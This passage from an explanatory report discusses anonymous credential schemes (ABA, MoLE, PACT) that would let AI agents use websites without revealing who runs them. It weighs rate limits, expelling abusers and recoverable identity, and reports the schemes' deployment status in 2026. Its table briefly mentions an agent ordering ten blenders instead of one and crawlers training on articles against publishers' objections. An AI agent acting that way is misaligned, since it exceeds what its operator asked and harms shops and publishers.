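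The table shows how far a rate limit helps with some of the problems in the earlier cases.

| Problem | Is a rate limit enough? | What else the site needs |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that overload the server | Usually | Limits on repeat registration |
| Copying a large archive | It slows the copying | Limits on repeat registration |
| Trying stolen passwords | Partly | A way to spot suspicious requests |
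| Training a model on an article | No | To know who has the copy |
| Ordering ten blenders instead of one | No | The agent's operator and its records |

Anonymity works best when the harm comes from the sheer volume of requests, because a limit does nothing about harm that takes a single request. A limit of 1,000 articles a day per company would do little for a publisher that objects to AI training. An anchor could require its members to promise not to train on what they read, but the publisher would need some way to find out who had broken the promise.

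Anonymity is also less useful to a customer placing an order, because the shop already has the customer's name and address. The shop doesn't have the name of the agent's operator, which it may need in a dispute. A site also needs to identify some of the bots that work for it. Nottingham gives the example of a vulnerability scanner, which a site might not want to admit based on its IP address alone.

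It seems most sensible to let agents read modest amounts of public pages anonymously, and to require names for placing orders or taking large quantities. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a similar system, in which anonymous personal agents would get free access up to a limit, training crawlers would negotiate licences, and sites would block agents only for malicious behaviour. Many publishers would find that last rule hard to accept, because they object to what an AI company does with their articles even if its crawler behaves perfectly.

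### Revealing or expelling an abuser

An anchor knows its members' names, but it can't tell which of them made a particular request. MoLE aims to keep this true even if the anchor and the site combine their records. An honest anchor therefore can't identify an abuser, even if a court orders it to.

The anchor can still expel a member by refusing to renew its endorsement, if it learns who is responsible in some other way. For example, a publisher could give each anonymous visitor different invented facts, as Seiden and colleagues did. If a company's chatbot later repeated a fact that appeared only on a page served to one of the anchor's members, the publisher could show the anchor the chatbot's answer. The anchor could then investigate that company without anyone identifying who sent the original request. This would work for misuse that becomes public, but not for password attacks.

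An expelled member could go on using its endorsement until it expired. Shorter validity periods would remove abusers sooner, but they would also reduce privacy. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) explains that they divide clients into smaller anonymity sets.

A system could instead let someone recover the name. For example, each proof could contain the member's encrypted name, with the key split between two organisations that would both have to agree to decrypt the name. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a related approach for China, based on government-verified legal identities. The company running the service wouldn't see who was behind an agent, but a legal process could reveal it.

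This would help a shop pursue a thief, but it would also make every member's anonymity depend on the people who control the process. A government could use it to find out who runs a bot that tracks its police, which is one of the bots Rescorla and Barnes set out to protect. Limiting the power to serious crimes would reduce the danger, but members would have to trust that the limit would hold. The ability to unmask an abuser doesn't seem worth that risk for reading public pages, because a few hundred page requests usually do little harm.

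### An early draft without a deployment

Rescorla and Barnes describe ABA as a work in progress that has "not yet seen significant security analysis". Their April version used a different type of credential, and the July version switched to MoLE, which is also unfinished. MoLE's engineers haven't settled how to replace old keys or exactly how spending a credential should work.

MoLE grew out of a workshop that Cloudflare hosted in London in May 2026. The participants' highest priority was to spare people repeated checks on different websites, and they counted AI agents in browsers as part of that (Schlesinger, 2026). Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced their work on Private Access Control Tokens on 22 June, according to *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026). *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) told website owners that the tokens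 were still not live on 31 July. Neither the tokens nor ABA appears to have reached ordinary websites by early December.

Researchers are also trying other designs. *STAR* (October 2026) uses protected hardware to limit anonymous requests, and *Clear Human Web* (November 2026) describes a system in which a person vouches for every client. The closest thing so far to a working version of ABA's credentials is Cloudflare Research's *ACT Demo*, where visitors can request and spend anonymous credits.
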